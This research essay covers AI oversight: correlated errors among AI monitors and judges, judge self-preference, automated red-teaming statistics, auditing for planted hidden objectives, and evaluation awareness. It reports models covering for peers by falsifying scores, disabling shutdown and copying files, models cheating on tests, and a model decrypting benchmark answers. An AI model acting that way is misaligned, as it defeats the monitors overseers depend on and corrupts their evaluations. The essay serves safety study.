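A single test can't show whether detectors hold up, because writers and detector makers both respond to the result. An independent auditor could run several rounds. The auditor would first set each detector's threshold to keep false positives under a policy cap of, say, 0.5%, using recent supervised work by the kind of people whose writing the detector will check. Paid writers would then have a fixed time and budget to produce AI texts that pass as human. Markers who didn't know the texts' origin would grade them, so that evading detection by ruining the essay wouldn't count as a success. After measuring recall, the auditor would give the texts to each detector's maker, wait for a retrained version, and let the writers try again.

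Each round would also need new human-written texts, including some that had been through grammar checkers and other common software. The auditor would report false positives separately for non-native writers, younger pupils and short answers. Showing with 95% confidence that a group's rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 texts with no false flags, so a test covering five groups would need at least 3,000 texts in every round. That is a lot of work, but the number is small compared with the millions of essays that schools run through detectors.

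Detectors would be holding up if every retraining restored recall to 90% without pushing any group's false positives above the cap, even if they were weak for a while after each new trick. If each recovery required more false accusations than the last, the writers would be winning even if recall returned to 90%. Experienced human readers should judge the same texts, since they did well at recognising disguised AI writing. If they could still recognise texts that the retrained detector missed, those texts would still contain clues that its developer could find.

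## Do the checker and the checked make the same mistakes?

Experienced readers are useful alongside a text detector because they sometimes catch texts that it misses. The same reasoning applies to a second AI checker, which adds cost but little benefit if it misses the same errors as the first or would have made the generator's mistakes itself.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, a violation gets past both 1% of the time. More generally, if their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

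$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to split shared errors into two parts. The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess from correlated errors. When both monitors have the same miss rate $p$, the formula simplifies to $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.6, both monitors miss the same 6.4% of violations, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

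A judge will probably mark another model's wrong answer as correct if the judge would have given the same answer.

### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

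Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people. Mistakes in the answer key also make good models appear to share errors, since two models that both give the true answer are both marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate models most, so it could explain part of the trend.

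Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a statistic they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples from the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected from their accuracies, and 1 is the maximum.

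For example, suppose each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions if they were independent, and two that are each right half the time would agree on about 33%. If each pair instead agrees on 90% of questions, CAPA is 0.46 for the more accurate pair and 0.85 for the less accurate one.

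Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the correction did not remove the trend that Kim and colleagues found.

They also had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%.

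Goel and colleagues compare AI judges to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but a simpler explanation may be enough. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it accepts mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

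### Whether the trend holds

The main dispute is over how much of the correlation between models' errors arises because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two checkers are always right on 80% of items and guess by independent coin tosses on the other 20%. Each misses 10% of all items and both miss the same 5%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.44 even though their guesses are independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adjusted for question difficulty on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. The correlations shrank considerably, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also looked at difficulty, but found models only slightly more alike on harder questions.

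The reason two checkers miss the same violations doesn't change how many get past both, but it does affect how a company can fix the problem. If some items are hard for every model, a second checker from another company won't help with them.

Newer evidence is mixed on the trend of better models making more similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens, and the human range comes from earlier research. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite of the trend, with a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, and an average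 of 0.90 among a group of weaker models. However, the test used 62 tasks, so the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together. Some of the 17 problems might be faulty, or the grading program might have failed to recognise correct answers, and either would count against every model. Chen found a similar excess on programming tasks, which were graded by running the code.

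Together, these results are good evidence that models' errors overlap far more than they would by chance. It is much less certain whether the overlap still grows as models improve.

### Telling the causes apart

A judge may accept another model's wrong answer because both learned the same falsehood from similar training data. It may also be lenient towards its own work, or work like it, or it may be covering for another model. A tester can separate these causes by keeping the quality of the answer the same and changing which model wrote it or what happens to that model afterwards. A judge that has learned a falsehood will accept it no matter who wrote it. A judge that favours itself will accept its own wrong answer more readily than an equally wrong one from another model. If a judge is covering for another model, its verdict will depend on what happens to that model afterwards.

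Instructing an AI judge to be stricter does little to catch falsehoods it shares with the model it is checking, because the judge also classifies them as true. Catching them requires information from elsewhere, such as a test result, a reference work or a person. People's errors are less correlated with a model's than another model's errors are, although some fake videos fool both human viewers and AI detectors.

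Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true one. The test then shows that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error. It misses the other four, where the models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

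On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. Without labels, the test could prove that 2% to 11% were false. Half of the claims were false by design, so these shares would be lower where most claims are true. The test would also miss an error like the one Xu's two judges made when both approved the same flawed benchmark, unless someone had asked about the flaw.

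### Judges of their own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) gave the name self-preference to a model's tendency to favour its own output over text from people or other models. It linked this to self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own text. But a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this was true of much of the self-preference in capable models. Harmful self-preference appeared mostly when the judge had itself answered the question incorrectly.

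A judge that seems to prefer its own wrong answer may only be guessing, because it couldn't answer the question itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating four earlier studies with a control. Wherever a judge had compared its own wrong answer with a better one, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose it. On average, the control explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

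The remaining self-preference varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 8B had favoured its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time on a reading test, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more often, by 7.6 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own by 22.9 points on a test of helpfulness. So some judges do favour their own answers, but most of what earlier studies measured was ordinary bad judging. The 2025 paper found that having the judge reason before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that it did.

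In a medical test reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would be a poor safeguard. Shared beliefs would produce this result, because a model that believes in the wrong treatment will recommend it and then rate that recommendation highly, whichever name is on it.

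Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models can be worse at judging an action in the conversation where they took it, which is a more avoidable problem. They had ten models rate actions for safety or correctness, either in that conversation or in a new one. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when the model rated its own code in the response that contained it, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

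The position of the code in the conversation mattered, whereas telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The effect of position was strongest when the model really had written the code. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions could therefore miss the problem entirely.

This bias is easy to reduce, since a monitor can start each check in a new conversation. A separate monitor like the one in Claude Code should already avoid most of it. Anthropic's self-assessment method, in which Claude rates a conversation right after responding, may be more prone to it. The risk is probably smaller when Claude rates the user's request than when it rates its own conduct.

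### Judges that approve almost everything

Some judges are lenient towards every model's output. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school pupils, then had the same 14 models judge all the feedback. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the project's own summary, the judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Because most of the feedback was correct, a judge could approve nearly everything and still be right most of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most wrong feedback, at 53.5%, but it also rejected the most correct feedback, at 16.2%.

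A majority vote is a bad way to combine such judges. If 14 judges each caught 25% of wrong items independently, a majority of at least eight would reject only about 1% of the wrong items. If four rejections were enough, the panel would catch about 48%. Under that four-rejection rule, if each judge wrongly rejected 4% of correct items, the panel would wrongly reject only about 0.2% of them. Real judges are not independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

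The Singapore team tested this four-vote rule by measuring the panel's largest error in estimating a model's accuracy. A majority vote reduced that error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while the four-vote rule reduced it to 2.8%. Correcting for each judge's known bias reduced it to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of human labelling. These are errors in a model's overall score, in which wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out, so a pupil could still get a wrong explanation of a bug even when the overall score is accurate.

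### Models that cover for other models

A checker could also recognise a violation and still not report it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in settings where doing the assigned task would lead to another model's shutdown. In one setting, described in the replication *Peer preservation in LLMs*, the model scores 20 of another agent's outputs against a benchmark. The outputs are designed to fail, and a failing score means the agent will be shut down. Company records show how well the two have worked together, including a trust score out of 10.

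All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They introduced errors into their reports, disabled the shutdown, behaved properly only when they expected monitoring, or copied the other model's files to another server. Rates of this behavior reached 99% in some settings and were higher when the other agent had been cooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, who led the research: "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all."

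The replication tested five of the models and found the same tendency, but not always at the same rate. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Another version replaced the AI agent under review with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested protected the employee about as often as they protected an AI agent. This gives little sign of a special loyalty among AI systems, but a grader that falsifies results to protect anyone is still unreliable.

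*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a separate experiment in which four models responded to a shutdown decision in three ways: overriding the instructions, refusing on principle, and complying fully. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a false score, because the person who assigned the task will notice it.

These settings are artificial in ways that probably raise the rates. The grader is told that a bad score means shutdown and given a record of its past work with the agent. A real monitor seldom needs either piece of information, so a developer can withhold both, but that may not be enough if a capable monitor can work out the consequences. The replication also cites the real attack that METR investigated, in which agents used a message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. Those agents were not checking each other, so the incident is only indirect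 evidence about monitors.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also let a problem through because each keeps to its own task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed which goal the agents gave up. A single agent wrote some of the programs, and a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, wrote the others.

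The team's program usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

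To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, a single agent's program scored 24 points higher on average, and the difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis allowed for these behaviours. Sonnet had each run's outcome before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

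Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even reviewers instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write the safety requirements first. Each team used the same model as the single agent it was compared with, and the single agent did check its work. So the teams mainly lacked clear responsibility, which a reviewer from another company wouldn't provide.

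### What a different model family buys

The usual advice is to choose a checker from a different company than the model it checks. The joint-miss formula shows what this can achieve. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of violations and a developer can afford one more:

| Second monitor's miss rate | Error correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 4.4% |
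| 25% | 0.3 | 6.4% |

Halving the correlation helps a little more than halving the second monitor's miss rate. But if the more independent monitor misses 25% of violations, the gain disappears.

Measured differences between families are smaller than in this example. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two of the families each contained only one model, which was less accurate. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether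 they came from the same family.

If two monitors each miss 10%, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. That reduction would disappear if the second monitor missed about 15% instead. Chen's results from models' actual answers also show a small family effect. Average correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of subjects, and 0.40 within and 0.38 across on a harder test.

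Larger panels face a similar limit. If the average correlation between $k$ judges is $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), whose title blames training on human preferences for the sameness, found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine judges from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

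Kohli's nine judges decided how two sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In two further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, because the weaker judges could outvote it. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

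A weaker judge does less harm when any single flag is enough to raise an alarm, because it can't overrule a better judge's flag. It can still add false alarms, but it adds fewer when the judges' errors are correlated. Two monitors that each flag 1% of innocent actions would together flag about 2% if their errors were independent, and 1.4% if the correlation were 0.6.

Diversity is still useful when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Chen found that a mixed group beat repeated answers from one model when the models were equally good. A developer choosing a second monitor should therefore compare candidates by how many known violations get past both the existing monitor and the candidate. This takes a large test. With 187 attacks, the number in Anthropic's largest recall test, joint miss rates of 6.4% and 3.7% would mean about 12 and 7 misses, too close to choose between confidently. With 1,000 attacks,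 the same rates would mean about 64 and 37 misses, a clearer difference.

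## Can automated red-teaming judge its own results?

Comparing monitors by the attacks they miss requires a large set of confirmed attacks. Automated red-teaming can generate thousands, but an AI judge usually decides which ones are real, and its mistakes end up in the results.

### The loop

People did red-teaming before it was automated. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as their size increased, but the other types, including a plain language model, did not.

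Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, handed the job to a loop of three models:

1. A red-team model writes a question.
2. The target, in their case a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answers it.
3. A judge scores the answer. Theirs was a classifier trained to recognise offensive text.
4. The score steers the next round, so that the red-team model writes more questions like those that scored well.

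The simplest version left out the fourth step. The red-team model wrote about 500,000 questions, and the judge marked a little under 4% of the answers as offensive. Training the red-team model with the judge's score as a reward raised that share above 40% in the most aggressive setting. The chatbot also gave out real phone numbers as its own and repeated private text from its training data.

Later systems often replace the classifier with a language model that follows written instructions. Some, such as Petri, also hold whole conversations with the target. The loop is otherwise much the same.

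### What the judge's errors do to the count

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 20 of them draw a harmful answer. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so the red team reports 67 successes, more than three times the true number. Nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes.

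Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

$$\text{recall} \times \alpha + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve this for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

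This correction turns the reported 6.7% back into 2%, but when harmful answers are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated false positive rate can change the result a lot. If the red team estimated that rate at 4% instead of 5%, it would calculate that 3.1% of answers were harmful, and if it estimated 6%, it would calculate 0.8%. Measuring a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled harmless answers, which is more answers than the whole experiment used.

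The errors also hide progress. Here is what the same judge would report if the developer fixed some of the failures and the red team tried again:

| | Harmful answers | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20 | 67 |
| Half the failures fixed | 10 | about 59 |
| All the failures fixed | 0 | 50 |

A developer who had halved the problem would see an improvement of about an eighth.

If a judge's error rates differ between models, its reported rates can be misleading even for ranking those models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each answer half of all requests harmfully and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has 76% recall and a 16% false positive rate on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1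 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake on other models. Studies seldom report a judge's accuracy separately for each target, so readers usually can't tell whether its errors differed between models.

### Rates that measure different things

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates can't be meaningfully compared if they count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own attack method against a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. The first figure counted a request as a success if any of 392 tries worked, while the second was based on one try per request. If a single try has a 1% chance of working, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 tries will work.

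Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, each given about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of unaltered requests given one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries as well. On one of the safest models in that comparison, 83% of the unaltered requests succeeded, compared with 88% for the best attack in the original study. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

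More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge has a 5% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 92% of requests after 50 tries at each.

Automated red-teaming can give misleading results when some of its test requests are acceptable to answer. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80% of the time in a category of forbidden political requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be plainly acceptable in two. A judge that only checks whether the model complied will count a helpful answer to an acceptable request as a safety failure.

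### A search that collects mistakes

In the loop, the judge's score also determines what the red-team model tries next. Suppose the red-team model tries 1,000 variations of the 67 flagged attempts in its second round. About 270 will be variations on real failures and 730 on the judge's mistakes. If half of the variations in each group turn out like the original, the judge will report about 500 successes, of which about 135 are real. The reported success rate rises from 6.7% to 50%, but nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are still mistakes.

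The judge's mistakes persist through the search because the judge repeats them on similar answers. If its errors were random, it would flag variations on a harmless answer no more often than other attempts, and the search would soon drop them. About four in five of the second round's successes would then be real.

Judges' errors are often far from random. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which common judges counted certain made-up answers as successes. An attack that works by confusing the target may produce more of these answers, so its success rate would partly measure how confused the target was. Huang and colleagues found and removed some answers that their judge had flagged even though they contained only technical markers. A red-team model rewarded by such a judge could learn to make the target produce nonsense.

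The problem gets worse as the target gets safer, because real failures become harder to find while the judge's mistakes stay just as easy to find. More of the search then goes into finding those mistakes. This is a form of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. AI screening of training data has a related weakness. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that harmful data can be made to pass the screening.

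One possible safeguard is to use one model to steer the search and another to give the final verdict. Huang and colleagues did this, but trained both models in the same way on similar data. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge for both jobs, the success rate was only modestly higher. The difference may have been small because the two models shared most of their mistakes, or because neither made many.

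People can also read the flagged answers. In the first example there are only 67, and a careful reader would discard the 49 flagged by mistake in an afternoon. Finding the two harmful answers that the judge missed is much harder, because they are among 933 unflagged ones. Someone who reads 200 of those at random has a 62% chance of seeing neither.

### Judges against human labels

Alexandra Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings when they built StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. Many earlier judges had mainly checked whether the target refused, and they substantially overstated how well attacks worked. Part of the reason was that attacks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make its answers less competent, so a judge that mainly checked for refusals could count useless instructions as a success. The StrongREJECT judge also scored how specific and convincing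 the answer was, and it agreed with people more closely.

In 2025 Francisco Eiras and colleagues found that safety judges can also miss many harmful answers. Changing only the style of the answers raised a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When the researchers deliberately manipulated the answers, some judges passed every harmful one as safe.

So a red team can't assume that its judge errs on the side of caution. False positives are mostly a problem for people comparing attacks, because they make useless methods look successful. Developers who use the judge to decide whether a model is safe enough to release are the ones mostly harmed when it misses harmful outputs. The same judge may be used for both purposes, although each calls for a different threshold.

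Human labels can show how accurate a judge is only if the study defines a successful attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that studies rarely do. People can also overrule a judge that was right. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests that tempt models to cheat on their tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat. After skimming the runs that the graders had flagged, peralice wrongly took them for false positives because the model's account of its work sounded honest. The model had misstated numbers in its code, in ways that changed what its solution did.

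### What a clean result can show

Most of the questions written by Perez and colleagues' most successful red-team model contained the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. To limit this repetition, the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence that kept the model's questions close to what it would have written before training. A weaker penalty produced more offensive answers but less varied questions.

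This is a predictable result of rewarding success alone. Once the red-team model finds one question that works, it earns more reward by repeating it than by looking for another kind of failure. A red team can report hundreds of successes that all come from one flaw, and when a developer fixes that flaw, the success rate will fall sharply even though every other flaw remains. Counting distinct kinds of failure would be more informative, but a person or, often, another model has to decide which failures are of the same kind.

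If a red team gets no harmful answers in 1,000 independent attempts, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If a judge with 90% recall checked the answers, the limit is about 0.33%. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

Even the 0.3% limit applies only to requests like those the red-team model writes. If that model never writes in Welsh, a thousand clean results don't show how the target model handles Welsh requests. A person who wants something harmful also won't pick requests at random, and needs only one that works.

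A confirmed failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result, because one example proves that the failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues accept using red-teaming to find such examples, but object to turning the examples into rates and comparing them. A developer looking for bugs to fix can tolerate a judge that raises many false alarms, as long as somebody reads them.

### Looking for flaws that someone planted

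Ordinary red-teaming can't measure its own miss rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the target has. Researchers can get around this by planting a known flaw. In March 2025 Anthropic reported training a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of the reward models that scored it. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

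In July of that year, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an auditing agent, an AI system that plans and runs such an investigation. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42%. A second kind of agent, which held many conversations with the target to look for odd behavior, found seven of ten planted quirks.

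These figures are useful because the researchers know which flaws they planted, but they are hard to apply to a real audit. AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour that the models don't disclose when asked. The auditing agents' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't always help an agent reach the right conclusion. A flaw that arises by accident in training might be easier or harder to find than any of these, so no single miss rate from planted flaws applies to it.

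A fair test should also include models with no planted flaw. Otherwise, an agent that always reports a hidden objective would look excellent.

Developers already use such agents to assess models before release. According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 2,300 automated investigations across about 1,150 scenarios and found improvements on almost every measure. The coverage was broad, but each scenario got only about two investigations on average. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 100 in a given scenario, two runs would miss it 98% of the time.

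Outsiders have begun to examine the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff work inside OpenAI to assess how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### When the target recognises the test

A test result is useful only if the target model would behave similarly outside the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes this doubtful. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could mislead a tester by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills, or by presenting itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

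Models now raise the possibility that they are being evaluated much more often than they used to. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that Apollo Research first saw this happen spontaneously in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and that a later measurement found 20.6%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* puts the figure for Mythos Preview at about 29% of transcripts. In December 2026, UK AISI reported on its tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, that model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

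The figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but differences in method are unlikely to fully explain such a large rise. Evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

The 96% figure includes cases where Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested but didn't conclude that it was. The figure is also hard to interpret without the rate for ordinary work, just as a detector's recall is hard to interpret without its false positive rate. If Mythos 5.2 raised the same question in 90% of its ordinary work, its suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that always suspects a test might behave the same way everywhere. If it raised the question in only 5% of ordinary work, testers would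 have a serious problem, because the model might behave differently when tested.

The figure also doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an Anthropic measure that comes closer. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The judge found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the number gives neither the direction nor the size of the change. The model might have refused something it would normally do, or done something it would normally refuse. The measurement also depends on another AI judge, and a person would find a wrong score there especially hard to notice.

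#### Does awareness make models behave better?

peralice tried a simple experiment in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Telling Fable 5.2 at the start that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop is large. It suggests that a test that openly looks like a test of behaviour could seriously understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

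A larger study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared agents' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

Their explanation is that the models misidentified the evaluation's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the correct purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might well bypass a restriction to try to score higher.

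This may reconcile the two results. peralice's sentence announced a benchmark and also revealed that it measured behaviour, which is close to stating the correct purpose. If so, what a model thinks tests measure matters more than how often it recognises them. An evaluation can then err in either direction, so testers can't discount every good result by a fixed amount.

In December, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company therefore combines fixed tests with auditing agents and with monitoring during training and internal use. More realistic tests should also help, since an inconsistent file or an implausible reply from a tool can reveal that a task is a test. But tests have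 to become more realistic as models improve, and a tester who misses such a clue cannot assume that the model missed it too.

#### "I thought it was a simulation"

A model that recognises a test can affect the results even when the test does not measure honesty. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A judge that compared only the final answers with the answer key would have marked those runs as correct.

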